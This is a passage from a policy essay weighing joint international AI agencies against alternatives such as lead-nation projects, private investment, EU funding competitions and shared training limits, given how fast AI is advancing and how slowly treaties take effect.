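METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models.

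In the earlier illustration of unanimity, four governments needed 6.25 months on average to approve a proposal. At twice the old pace, AI would advance in that time as far as it used to in 12.5 months, or in about seven or 18 months at the ends of METR's range. By the time the members approved a training run, the next generation of models could already have made the safety tests they relied on obsolete.

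The proposed limits on AI training have quickly become outdated. In October 2023, Hausenloy and colleagues suggested banning training runs outside MAGIC above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. In January 2026, Forethought proposed a limit of 10²⁷, a thousand times higher. The two plans have somewhat different aims, so the gap doesn't only reflect progress. But they were published 27 months apart, and OCCAR's members took 33 months to bring one agreed amendment into force. Forethought's plan sensibly lets the organisation change the limit without amending the treaty.

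Setting up an agency also takes time. GCAP's agency awarded its first joint contract more than two years after the three states signed their treaty. Intelsat took two years to get from the American law that started it to its first agreements, even though the partners left the hardest questions for later. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a simple extrapolation of METR's results puts recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI fully drives its own improvement, less than a year away. If that is even roughly right, a new treaty body would start work after the decisions it was meant to control.

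### The case for doing without a joint agency

A lead nation, as in the F-35 programme, could start sooner, with its partners contributing money, chips or researchers. Forethought lists bureaucracy and the larger number of people who could leak secrets among the main drawbacks of an international project compared with a purely American one. Its main argument for sharing control is that no single country should have power over a technology this important. A lead-nation project would not address that concern, because the partners could ask the lead nation not to use the AI in a war but could not stop it.

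Private companies could also do the work. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under rules set by a government, with shareholders from many countries. It argues that this would be more practical than copying CERN, Intelsat or the Manhattan Project, especially if AGI is near, because the companies already exist. Foreign shareholders would receive part of the profits. However, a government with a small shareholding has much less influence than one with a veto on a board, and the company's home government would still make the rules.

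Europe is trying something in between. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) announced a competition to fund one project that will train an advanced model. The competition is run with the EU's existing supercomputing body, which avoids negotiating a new treaty or dividing the work among national companies in advance. France, Germany and the Commission have also planned a joint non-profit initiative. CFG's *Frontier AI initiative* listed governance among the choices they still had to get right.

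Finally, states could regulate AI jointly without building a joint system. MAGIC combines a joint laboratory with a ban on large training runs elsewhere, but the ban does not depend on the laboratory. States that agreed only on limits and inspections would not have to choose a supplier, satisfy their manufacturers or raise €33 billion. Their inspectors would still face METR's difficulties in interpreting a company's evidence, and would have less leverage than a paying customer.

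Abecassis and colleagues mainly want countries without leading AI companies to have assured access to the technology, which regulation alone would not provide. These countries may not need to build everything themselves to get it. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that they cannot match the United States or China across the whole industry, from chips to applications, and should not cut themselves off from valuable partnerships. For governments whose main aim is to prevent dangerous AI, common limits seem the better place to start, because they require agreement on far fewer things than a joint agency does. Governments that mainly want access have a stronger reason to pool their money, but they could begin by buying computing capacity together and attempt a joint model only after they had shown they could agree on that.
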